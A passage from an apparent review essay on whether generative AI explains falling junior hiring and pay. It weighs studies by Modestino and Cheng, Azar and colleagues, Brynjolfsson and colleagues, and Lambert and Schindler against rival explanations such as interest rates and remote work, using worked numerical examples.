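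The average experience requested rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, or about four months. This could happen because employers asked for more under the same job titles, or because they advertised more senior titles. Modestino and Cheng separate the two with a shift-share split, which applies the logic of Kitagawa's decomposition to years of experience. Suppose a company advertises under two titles:

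| Title | Share of vacancies before | Share after | Years requested before | Years requested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 50% | 45% | 3 | 4 |
| Lead engineer | 50% | 55% | 7 | 7 |

The average experience required rises from 5.0 years to 5.65. It would have been 5.5 with the old mix of titles and the new requirements, so higher requirements within titles account for 0.5 years of the rise. It would have been 5.2 with the new mix and the old requirements, so the change in mix accounts for 0.2. Together these come to 0.7, slightly more than the actual rise of 0.65, because the company raised the requirement for the title it was advertising less.

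In the real data, changes within job titles added about 0.35 years to the average experience requirement, and changes in the mix of titles added only 0.01. Modestino and Cheng conclude that employers raised their requirements for junior posts. But a title such as "Software Engineer" covers several levels. If an employer stops advertising graduate posts under that title but keeps advertising experienced ones, the average rises even if no post's requirements change. Among vacancies that specified years of experience, the share requiring three or fewer fell from 29% to 22% between October 2022 and October 2023. If those vacancies require 2 years on average and the rest 6.6, that drop alone would add about 0.3 years to the average. The higher average may therefore mostly reflect the loss of junior vacancies.

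Some of those vacancies may also still exist but no longer count as junior. An employer that raises a requirement from three years of experience to four turns a junior vacancy into a senior one by this definition. In October 2022 there were about 20 junior vacancies for every 50 senior ones. If employers raised the requirement on two of those 20, there would be 18 junior and 52 senior vacancies, and the ratio of junior to senior vacancies would fall by 13% without the loss of a single job. Other employers may have stopped giving a figure, since the share of vacancies without one rose from 30% to 35% over the following year. Modestino and Cheng get similar results when they predict the missing figures from other features of the vacancy.

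Whichever happened, knowing about AI did not protect juniors. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior vacancies asking for at least one AI or machine-learning skill fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or 46%, while senior ones fell by 9%. (The paper gives 86% for juniors because it divides the fall by the later number.)

Modestino and Cheng also report that the remaining junior vacancies shifted towards problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but the evidence is thin. For each skill, they compared the junior share of vacancies asking for it in November 2023 with a projection of the previous year's trend. The projection for interpersonal communication had reached zero, so an actual share of 21% counted as a gain of 21 percentage points. The gains for problem solving and attention to detail were only 3.6 and 2.0 points.

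### Lower starting pay and fewer graduates

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) uses Revelio Labs' records of 138 million US workers. The authors scored each firm by the AI exposure of the occupations it employed just before ChatGPT's release, then compared the least exposed fifth of firms with all the others. Starting pay at the more exposed firms fell by 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level staff relative to the least exposed firms, while senior starting pay held steady. By 2024, the junior share of new positions had fallen by about 4 percentage points, and the mid-level share had risen by about as much.

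The share of graduates also fell among people starting junior and mid-level jobs at exposed firms, but not among those starting senior ones. This doesn't necessarily mean employers lowered their stated requirements. Among the software vacancies Modestino and Cheng studied, the share with a degree requirement only fell from 55% to 54% in the year after October 2022.

Mid-level employment rose while pay fell, which Azar and colleagues take as evidence that the supply of mid-level workers grew faster than demand for them. A change in demand alone should have moved employment and pay in the same direction. They think the extra candidates were juniors who either won early promotion or couldn't find junior work and applied one level up. Promotions from junior to mid-level rose at exposed firms in 2023 and 2024, but the effect was back to zero by 2025.

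The argument depends on mid-level employment having grown, but the results show only that its share grew. Suppose a firm has 60 juniors, 20 mid-level staff and 20 seniors, which is close to the average in the data. If it loses five juniors, the mid-level share rises from 20% to 21% although nobody has joined that level. But the senior share would rise by just as much, and Azar and colleagues found that the senior share was roughly stable among existing staff. Mid-level employment therefore probably grew relative to senior employment, though not necessarily in absolute terms.

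Firms may also have changed job titles. Suppose a firm hires four juniors at $46,000, two stronger juniors at $55,000 and four mid-level people at $70,000. The next year it hires the same kinds of people at the same pay, but gives the two stronger juniors a mid-level title. Average junior pay falls from $49,000 to $46,000 (6%) and average mid-level pay from $70,000 to $65,000 (7%), although pay hasn't fallen for any kind of recruit. The mid-level share of hires rises from 40% to 60%. If the two stronger juniors are more likely to have degrees than the other juniors but less likely than the other mid-level recruits, the share of hires with degrees also falls at both levels.

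Azar and colleagues suggest that firms are giving mid-level titles to less educated people who would previously have been juniors. But retitling can't explain everything. It would leave average pay across all ten recruits at $57,400, whereas starting pay at exposed firms fell by 4.5% for all levels combined, and the overall graduate share of recruits fell too. Revelio Labs also estimates much of its pay data, partly from job title and seniority. Its estimates would tend to assign mid-level pay to retitled juniors, which would hide some of the fall in the mid-level average.

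Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín have since rewritten the study as *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (2026). The new version compares occupations within the same firm and year, and only in industries such as finance, information and professional services. The main text no longer includes the results on graduates or on the share of staff at each level. The new pay estimates compare an occupation at the 10th percentile of exposure with one at the 90th.

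| Change in starting pay | 2025 version: exposed firms against the least exposed | 2026 version: high against low exposure, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −6.3% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −5.9% | −3.2% |
| Senior | No significant fall | −1.8% (not significant) |

Junior pay falls in both versions, but the estimated fall in mid-level pay is only about half as large in the revision, so there is less for a surplus of mid-level candidates to explain. The revision also divides each level by age. Junior pay fell in every age group, with the largest estimated fall among those over 40. At mid-level, the fall was concentrated among workers under 40.

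The estimated fall in pay across all new positions is 10.8%, which is puzzling because it is larger than the fall at any single level. A shift in hiring towards lower-paid levels could produce this result, but it would mean exposed occupations were filling relatively more junior posts, the opposite of the 2025 finding. The discrepancy may instead arise because the separate estimates use different samples and weights.

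### Falling pay in one dataset and stable pay in another

These falls are hard to reconcile with ADP's payroll records, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had changed little with exposure. Azar and colleagues find some support for them in official statistics. In a government survey of employers, median hourly pay in highly exposed occupations was 4.9% lower in 2025 than if it had kept pace with pay in less exposed ones, with no detectable loss of employment. But their average estimate for the years since ChatGPT is only about a quarter as large without the statistical weights they use to make the occupations more comparable.

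The studies may differ partly because starting pay reacts sooner than the pay of people already employed. If starting pay falls by 10% and a fifth of the staff are new, average pay falls by only 2%. But in ADP's records, starting pay for young recruits also shows no clear link with exposure, and starting pay for older recruits grew slightly faster in exposed jobs. Firm size doesn't explain the difference either, because the pay falls in Azar and colleagues' data are about twice as large at firms with more than 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50, and ADP's clients tend to be large.

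The two studies also divide workers differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort ADP's records by age, which puts older people who start junior jobs in the same group as newly hired directors. Averaging pay within age groups could therefore hide a fall in pay for junior positions. More selective hiring could also hide a fall in young recruits' pay by keeping weaker applicants out of the average. Adjusting for recruits' education and experience changes Azar and colleagues' estimate very little.

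The remaining difference is how the two datasets measure pay. ADP records the base salaries employers pay, while Revelio Labs combines advertised pay, visa applications and self-reported salaries with estimates from a model. The model can't be the only reason for the disagreement, because advertised pay alone fell by 8.7% by 2026. But many advertisements don't include a salary, and some recruits negotiate more than the advertised amount. Payroll records are the better guide to what people earn, while Azar and colleagues' method is better for comparing similar jobs. Applying that method to payroll records would be the obvious way to find out which result holds.

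Comparisons across the whole economy have a further problem, because pay in unexposed jobs may be rising for separate reasons. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out that building data centres has raised pay for electricians and builders. Azar and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their main study through their choice of industries. It matters more for a related calculation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), in which the same three economists attribute about 28% of the fall in graduates' pay advantage since 2022 to slower pay growth in exposed occupations. They describe the result as noncausal.

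The two datasets are more consistent on job moves. Azar and colleagues find that the share of workers moving to another employer each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more in highly exposed jobs, a difference equal to 29% of the share before ChatGPT. Moves out of work for longer than 90 days did not change significantly. Overall, departures fell at every level and in every age group. ADP's records also show that young people in exposed jobs leave less often than before.

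Changing employer is one of the main ways people get a rise, so fewer moves can hold pay down even when nobody loses a job. Before ChatGPT, a firm that offered 1% more pay in the most exposed fifth of jobs lost about 5.2% fewer workers, but afterwards only about 2.9% fewer. Azar and colleagues convert this elasticity into a gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and what the worker earns:

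Gap as a share of pay = 1 ÷ (2 × elasticity)

With unrounded elasticities, the gap widens from 9.7% to 17.0% of pay. Azar and colleagues present this as an illustration of what the formula implies. If AI reduces demand for exposed work, people in those jobs get fewer outside offers and have less reason to leave, so the wider gap needn't mean that employers have gained power for some separate reason.

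Neither dataset shows junior pay rising with exposure. Under Autor and Thompson's argument, it would rise if AI had taken over the simple tasks. The combination of higher experience requirements and flat or falling pay looks more like a sign of weak demand, which lets employers ask for more experience without paying more. Experienced workers may be doing better, since the Dallas Fed's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026) reports rising pay for them in exposed fields.

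### Middle managers

The mid-level workers in Azar and colleagues' study include people who may not manage anyone, such as senior tax accountants. A firm could therefore have more mid-level staff and fewer layers of management.

US managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, according to Gallup, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. About two-thirds of the increase since 2013 had happened by 2024. Most managers have smaller teams than the average. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) reports that 66% have fewer than ten direct reports and 13% have 25 or more. Allwork.Space's *Managers are being stretched thin as average team size jumps to 12* (2026) attributes the latest rise to growth in these very large teams. If each manager in that 13% had taken on about nine more people, that alone would have raised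 the average by the full 1.2.

Many firms have also cut management posts. Fortune reports that 41% of employees in a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry said their employer had trimmed layers of management. Vacancies for middle managers fell 42% from a peak in April 2022, according to a Revelio Labs count cited by Bara in *The trend towards delayering to gain agility has left middle management*. The peak came seven months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline.

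Theory gives no clear prediction to test against these figures. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives conditions under which AI leads to fewer layers and larger teams, and the pressure to replace people is sometimes greatest at intermediate levels. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the number of workers per expert falls at first, because early AI either reduces the need for front-line workers while barely changing the need for experts, or gives experts more problems to solve. The number rises only as the technology matures. By that account, firms that widened teams early may have created bottlenecks.

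*Skill Deprioritization* reports the closest link to AI, a fall in demand for coordination skills at more exposed companies. The effect grew after the release of GPT-4, a more capable model. This timing suggests AI may have contributed, but companies that had decided to remove managers gradually for other reasons could have produced the same pattern.

### What a count of juniors measures

Entry-level software jobs are probably harder to get than they were in 2022, and junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI may also pay less than they otherwise would have. It is less certain that the work itself has changed. The evidence on skills is weak, and Wang and colleagues' estimate of how far employers redesigned junior jobs depends on how they treat the interaction term. Junior jobs may therefore involve much the same work as before, but employers may offer them to different people on different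 terms.

This affects each way of counting juniors differently. Suppose all ten juniors in the invented accounting office are under 26, and two leave.

| What the office does | Juniors by title | Staff under 26 | Vacancies asking for three years or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires two graduates but calls them "associates" | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Hires two 28-year-olds with four years' experience as juniors | 10 | 8 | 0 |
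| Hires nobody | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the new title counted as senior, the first row would look like a loss of junior jobs in résumé data but not in payroll data sorted by age. The second row would look like a loss in payroll data but not in résumé data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this difference may be why their results on junior hiring conflict with those of another study, which used Revelio Labs' seniority levels instead of age. But both kinds of count have fallen in the US, so neither new titles nor older recruits can easily explain the whole decline.

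Relabelling is a particular risk for Hosseini and Lichtinger's result, because a new title can move a junior into their senior group. If relabelling explained the whole 9% fall in junior employment that they estimate, the average adopting firm would have moved about 20 of its 226 juniors into a senior group of 320, making that group about 6% larger. They found no such break from the earlier trend in senior employment. New titles for existing staff should also have appeared as promotions, but these firms made only about one extra promotion every three years.

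Chandar and Klein Teeselink found 3% fewer juniors and 6.7% more seniors at foreign offices of AI-adopting companies, a result that is more open to this objection. In an office with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, giving one junior a senior title would cut the number of juniors by about 3% but raise the number of seniors by only 1.4%. Relabelling could therefore account for all of the fall in juniors but only about a fifth of the rise in seniors.

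## Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

AI is one of several possible reasons why US firms employ fewer juniors. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Many office staff kept working from home after the pandemic, and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom in 2021. These changes affected many of the same occupations as generative AI, so researchers can easily mistake one cause for another.

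### Exposed vacancies fell before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet base their case for interest rates on timing. In 238 million US job postings from Lightcast, they found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began to rise, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment fell later because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. Few firms could have replaced staff with AI by then. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

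Exposed occupations may also be unusually sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries among the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more than other postings in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

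New York Fed economists found a similar pattern using a different exposure score, which draws on records of how people use Claude. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), they report that the gap in job postings between more and less exposed occupations opened before 2022, showed no clear break after ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023. If AI were gradually displacing exposed work, the gap should have kept growing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank, Sabet and colleagues warn against treating the release as a clean natural experiment. They note that even in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment began to flatten relative to senior employment in mid-2022, before the release.

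Iscenko and Curto Millet, and the New York Fed economists, also find that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. This counts against the view that AI mainly replaces juniors, but both results rely on Lightcast's seniority labels, which miss many junior posts. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) also uses Lightcast data but measures the share of vacancies that ask for three years' experience or less. That share fell furthest in exposed occupations. If an employer raises the requirement for a job from three years' experience to five without changing the title, the share will fall but the seniority label may not change.

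### Why a general slowdown shrinks the youngest group first

In Iscenko and Curto Millet's hypothetical hiring freeze, the youngest age group shrank although employers had not singled it out. A partial cut has a similar effect. Suppose an occupation has 400 workers aged 22 to 25 and 4,000 older ones. Each year employers hire 100 people aged 22, and 100 workers turn 26 and move into the older group. Employers also hire 100 older people, and 200 older workers leave. Both groups stay the same size until employers cut hiring by 30% at every age:

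| Workers | Before the cut | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25 | 400 | 370 (−7.5%) | 340 (−15%) | 280 (−30%) |
| Older | 4,000 | 3,970 (−0.75%) | 3,940 (−1.5%) | 3,880 (−3%) |

Each group gets 30 fewer recruits a year, but the older group is ten times as large, and younger colleagues keep joining it as they age. By the same arithmetic, the 19% shortfall in the ADP data could have arisen if employers had cut hiring in exposed occupations by about 21% at every age, relative to other occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026.

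This weakens one of the main replies from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. In the example, a single cut in hiring makes the young group shrink for four years, provided hiring stays at the lower level. But interest rates have since come down, so anyone who blames them has to explain why hiring didn't recover. If the ageing argument is right and employers made one lasting cut in 2022, the gap should stop widening by about the end of 2026, when everyone in the age group will have been hired after the cut.

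Evidence on who gets hired weakens the argument more. In the example, hiring is cut equally at every level, so young people make up half of all recruits before and after. But Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, and found that the junior share had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in every country. Entry-level hires were down 14% to 29%, while senior hires were 5% to 21% above their earlier average. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that downturns usually hurt young workers most, so a slowdown could still have lowered the junior share without AI. Even then, firms would have had to shift hiring away from juniors in particular, which ageing alone doesn't explain.

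The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as new graduates often do, rather than to layoffs. Any cause that reduces hiring could produce this pattern, so it doesn't favour AI over interest rates as the explanation.

### Are exposed jobs sensitive to interest rates?

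Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, tested the interest-rate explanation using Zens and co-authors' earlier estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to rates. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August 2026 revision of their main study, controlling for this sensitivity narrows the gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

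The test is less conclusive than those figures suggest. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020, mainly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't distinguish between young and older workers. They may be a poor guide to how banks and consultancies treated graduates in 2022. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that its own measure of interest-rate sensitivity was too weak to rule out rates as a cause.

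In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker estimates how industries, rather than occupations, respond to monetary policy shocks, meaning changes in interest rates that markets did not expect. Industries more exposed to AI are not unusually sensitive to these shocks on average. Tucker calculates that the shocks could account for up to a quarter of the 12% relative decline in young workers' employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring.

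Hosseini and Lichtinger used interest-rate shocks to test whether firms that later adopted AI had always been more sensitive to rates. After an unexpected tightening between 2015 and 2021, junior employment did not differ significantly between later adopters and other firms, and total employment grew slightly more at the later adopters. This makes it less likely that adopters lost juniors because of interest rates. But the shocks in those years were small compared with the 2022–23 increase of more than 5 percentage points. Firms saw a large part of that increase coming, and neither Tucker's test nor this one directly measures the effect of expected rate rises.

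In Sweden, interest rates may explain the fall in vacancies better than the fall in young workers' employment. The central bank began raising rates in April 2022, and Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues found that vacancies began to fall immediately, both in occupations more exposed to AI and in those less exposed. Vacancies in highly exposed occupations fell about 12% further than others after the rate rise, and any extra fall after ChatGPT's release was too small to distinguish from chance. But within the same employers, young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected.

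In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues find no correlation between an occupation's exposure to AI and its sensitivity to interest rates. If they are right, it is unclear why vacancies fell further in exposed occupations when rates rose. Something else that changed in spring 2022, such as the end of a post-pandemic hiring boom, may have contributed.

A study of Finland by Kauhanen and Rouvinen used a similar method and found no comparable fall among young workers. Finland also had rising interest rates, remote work and ChatGPT, so none of these seems to reduce youth employment everywhere.

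### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler blame remote work instead. A junior who works at home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues. They cite Emanuel and co-authors, who found that software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their code, and that younger and newer staff benefited most. The same researchers estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the increase in unemployment among young US graduates since 2019.

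In Lambert and Schindler's model, a firm values a junior partly for the work done now and partly for the chance of gaining a senior later. Suppose a senior accountant is worth $50,000 to the invented accounting office over the time she is likely to stay. A junior brings in $5,000 a year after subtracting pay and the senior time spent on supervision. Each year the junior has a 25% chance of becoming a senior and a 20% chance of leaving, and the office discounts future income at 5%:

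Value of a junior = (5,000 + 0.25 × 50,000) ÷ (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25) = $35,000

If remote work adds $2,000 a year to the cost of supervision and slows learning enough to cut the chance of promotion to 20%, the value of hiring a junior drops to about $28,900. Hiring in the model is proportional to this value, so the office would hire 17% fewer juniors even if software could do none of their work.

The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Financial analysts score high on both, and electricians low on both. If firms stop hiring junior analysts because they are hard to train remotely, a researcher who measures only AI exposure will mistakenly blame AI, an error called omitted-variable bias.

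Lambert and Schindler therefore estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately and then together. Each figure below is the change in the junior share of hires, in percentage points, for an occupation or firm one standard deviation more exposed. The last row, a replication by Brynjolfsson and colleagues with ADP's payroll data, compares 2025 with 2019, while the other rows compare 2023–25 with earlier years.

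| Data | AI alone | AI, controlling for remote work | Remote work alone | Remote work, controlling for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Résumés, by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| ADP payroll | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The first row shows how the bias arises. The estimates imply that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI is typically about 0.65 standard deviations more exposed to remote work:

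AI alone (−1.34) ≈ effect of AI (−0.41) + effect of remote work (−1.42) × overlap (0.65)

On these figures, remote work accounts for about 70% of the apparent effect of AI, while AI accounts for only about 16% of the apparent effect of remote work. The pattern also appears in the experience employers ask for, where the estimate for AI changes sign once remote work is included. Lambert and Schindler repeated the comparison with other measures of both kinds of exposure, and the remote-work estimate was larger in 21 of 24 cases.

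### Opposite results from payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and got the opposite result. In ADP's data, controlling for remote work makes the AI estimate larger, and the remote-work estimate turns positive. They attribute the difference to the datasets, but the two studies also define juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler use Revelio Labs' seniority levels, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. Remote work could make firms avoid inexperienced people of any age, and grouping workers by age would partly miss that effect.

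The ADP result is also less clear than it appears from the 2025 figure alone. With remote work included, the AI estimate relative to 2019 was already −0.64 in 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. The estimate for 2018 was −0.59, so 2019 seems to have been an unusually good year for juniors in exposed occupations. Measured from 2018 instead, the 2025 estimate would be −0.93.

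Lambert and Schindler's comparison has a different weakness, because they measure remote work better than they measure AI. Their remote-work score comes from the arrangements employers offered in 2021 and 2022, while their AI score comes from a language model's estimates in 2023 of what AI could do. They ran simulations to see whether noise in the AI score could lead them to attribute a real AI effect to remote work, and this happened in only 4.8% of cases even when the noise was as large as the signal. But they simulated only random errors, and the AI score also has a systematic flaw, since a task that AI takes over completely can score no higher than one it only speeds up.

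Lambert and Schindler have more direct evidence for remote work as an explanation. They matched firms with similar exposure to remote work and generative AI, then compared those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 with those that hadn't. The junior share of hires and vacancies later fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards. Lambert and Schindler had no measure of AI adoption at this scale, so AI could explain part of the difference.

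Timing is a problem for the remote work explanation too. Remote work spread in 2020, but the junior share of hires didn't drop steeply until late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms adjusted their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent. This is plausible, but it would mean that remote work took two years or more to affect junior hiring, whereas critics of the AI explanation object that AI had too little time to affect it.

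Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap among young workers in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can't easily explain. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms hired fewer junior software engineers after an earlier contract review led them to buy Copilot, since there is no reason for the review dates to depend on firms' remote-work policies. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out large effects of AI. Their criticism applies to studies that infer AI's effect from how exposed occupations are to it.

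### Education and trends from before ChatGPT

Accounting for education weakens the ADP result much more than accounting for interest rates or remote work does. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth. The first column of results covers firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues can follow from 2018, and the second covers a larger group they can follow from 2021.

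| Control added | Firms followed from 2018 | Firms followed from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work (Lambert and Schindler's measure) | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (significant only at 10%) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues read these results as a range. If the share of graduates is a proxy for a separate problem, such as pupils learning less during the pandemic, the lower figures are better estimates. But generative AI may be particularly good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure, and the higher figures would be better.

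The data can't settle this because exposed occupations and graduate occupations overlap so much. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so there are no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made little difference. This suggests a wider problem with graduate jobs, though all of these jobs are at least somewhat exposed. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which a problem specific to graduates wouldn't explain. This gap is visible for workers up to age 30.

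The relative position of young people in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT, which raises a further doubt about AI's role. During the pandemic, they did much better than young people in less exposed occupations, whose jobs were harder to do from home. By mid-2020 their relative position was about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It had returned to that level by November 2022 and has since fallen to about 17 points below it. A simple return to normal doesn't explain this further fall, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues list among the reasons to think AI matters.

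Their argument rules out a mere reversal of the pandemic's effects. But the relative position of exposed workers fell by roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. If AI became the cause in 2023, the decline happened to continue at almost the same pace. Alternatively, a single cause, such as a long-term change in graduate work, may have been present throughout.

### Over-hiring, offshoring and the supply of graduates

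Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back. In 2022 the US also stopped letting firms immediately deduct the full cost of software development from their taxable income, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Both changes probably affected software jobs, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the later drop in technical hiring to the wider slump. But these changes can't explain the whole ADP gap, because it barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

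Offshoring could reduce junior hiring in the US if firms moved routine work to cheaper countries. But the decline also appears among receptionists and bank tellers, whose jobs are hard to move abroad, which is evidence against offshoring as the main cause. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found that companies adopting AI employed fewer juniors in their foreign offices, where offshoring should have increased the number.

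More graduates looking for work would push down starting pay and might raise unemployment, but this should not by itself reduce the number of young people in exposed jobs. More time in education could reduce that number. Tucker notes that workers in exposed occupations have become more educated. If more of them take a master's degree before their first job, fewer will be working by age 24, even if employers want as many juniors as before.

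The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* tests several causes together, including weaker overall demand for labour, the loss of manufacturing jobs and a fall in the foreign-born population. CIO Dive reports that the St. Louis Fed economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, measured by how many employers want people who can work with AI. That demand could rise because AI is replacing junior workers, or because firms are building AI products while cutting jobs elsewhere for other reasons.

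### What the objections mean for hiring and for job content

Interest rates are the best explanation for the fall in vacancies during 2022, and they probably account for part of the later loss of young workers. They are also a likely reason for the early shift in senior vacancies that Wang and colleagues found, so they probably affect how each level adjusts as well as how many people firms hire.

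The ageing argument also applies when juniors are defined by job title, because junior groups depend on new recruits, while firms can fill senior posts by promotion. Hosseini and Lichtinger could therefore have found a larger fall among juniors even if AI-adopting firms had cut all hiring equally. Raymond and Dillon's results are harder to explain this way, because they concern hiring itself, which fell for junior engineers but not for experienced ones.

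Remote work is a serious rival explanation for both the shift in hiring from juniors to seniors and the changes in the terms employers offer. If beginners are harder to train at home, employers have a reason to ask for more experience under the same job title, as Modestino and Cheng found in software. Lambert and Schindler find that the gap between senior and junior starting pay widened with exposure to remote work, but not with exposure to AI. The fall in junior starting pay that Azar and colleagues attribute to AI could therefore be partly due to remote work.

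These causes would not obviously lead employers to remove AI-exposed tasks from the junior jobs they still advertise. A bank facing higher interest rates may hire fewer analysts, and a consultancy with empty offices may prefer experienced ones, but neither has a particular reason to drop data entry or report drafting from junior jobs. Evidence that employers are redesigning these jobs would therefore point more specifically to AI than a fall in hiring does. So far, though, Wang and colleagues' estimate of redesign is small, and Hosseini and Lichtinger's evidence that employers are dropping exposed tasks from junior advertisements is only marginally significant.

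## What fewer junior hires would do to the hierarchy over time

Most seniors start out as juniors, so a lasting cut in junior hiring eventually leaves fewer people qualified for senior jobs. This is true whether firms cut back because of AI, interest rates or remote work. Several economists have modelled how long the loss takes to appear and whether firms have enough reason to prevent it.

### Ten years at one firm

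Suppose a firm has 60 juniors and 40 seniors. Each year it promotes 10% of its juniors, another 10% of juniors leave, and 10% of seniors leave. It hires 12 juniors a year to replace the six it promotes and the six who leave, and never hires seniors from outside. Then it halves junior hiring to six a year.

| Year | Juniors, no cut | Seniors, no cut | Juniors, hiring halved | Seniors, hiring halved |
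|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 44 | 49 | 43 |
| 4 | 60 | 47 | 42 | 44 |
| 6 | 60 | 49 | 38 | 43 |
| 8 | 60 | 51 | 35 | 42 |
| 10 | 60 | 53 | 33 | 41 |
| Eventually | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The number of seniors keeps rising for four years after the cut because the firm is still promoting people it hired earlier. Before the cut, it was promoting six juniors a year and losing only four seniors, so it was already becoming more senior. After ten years it has 41 seniors, one more than it started with. A manager who looked only at the senior headcount would see no problem, although the firm would have had 53 seniors without the cut.

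Less than four years of data since ChatGPT's release therefore can't show whether firms are heading for a shortage. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that senior employment kept growing at firms that adopted generative AI, but it would also have kept growing for that long in this example.

### Pyramid or diamond

The chief AI officer of the consulting firm PwC has predicted that firms will change from pyramids, with many juniors at the base, to diamonds, with more people in the middle. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a change would last. It uses a simplified model of a firm with two levels, and calls the firm a diamond if it has fewer juniors than seniors.

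In their model, each firm has a fixed number of tasks, and a senior can complete more of them than a junior. Juniors learn by working, and each has some chance of qualifying as a senior by the next period. The number of seniors is stable when promotions match departures, which fixes the long-run ratio:

Juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who qualify × share of juniors who stay)

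For the firm in the example, this is 10% ÷ 10%, or one junior per senior. Halving its hiring eventually halves the firm's size but leaves that ratio unchanged. Until then the firm is diamond-shaped, with about 0.8 juniors per senior after ten years.

The formula for the ratio of juniors to seniors doesn't include productivity, so if AI lets either group do more work, the firm eventually needs fewer of both, in the old proportions. Only faster learning changes the ratio permanently, and learning has to speed up a great deal before seniors outnumber juniors. With the values from one of Friebel and colleagues' simulations, the ratio starts at 7.5 juniors per senior. If AI raises the chance of qualifying from 10% to 30% per period, the ratio falls to 2.5, which is still a pyramid. If the chance rises to 95%, the ratio falls to 0.8.

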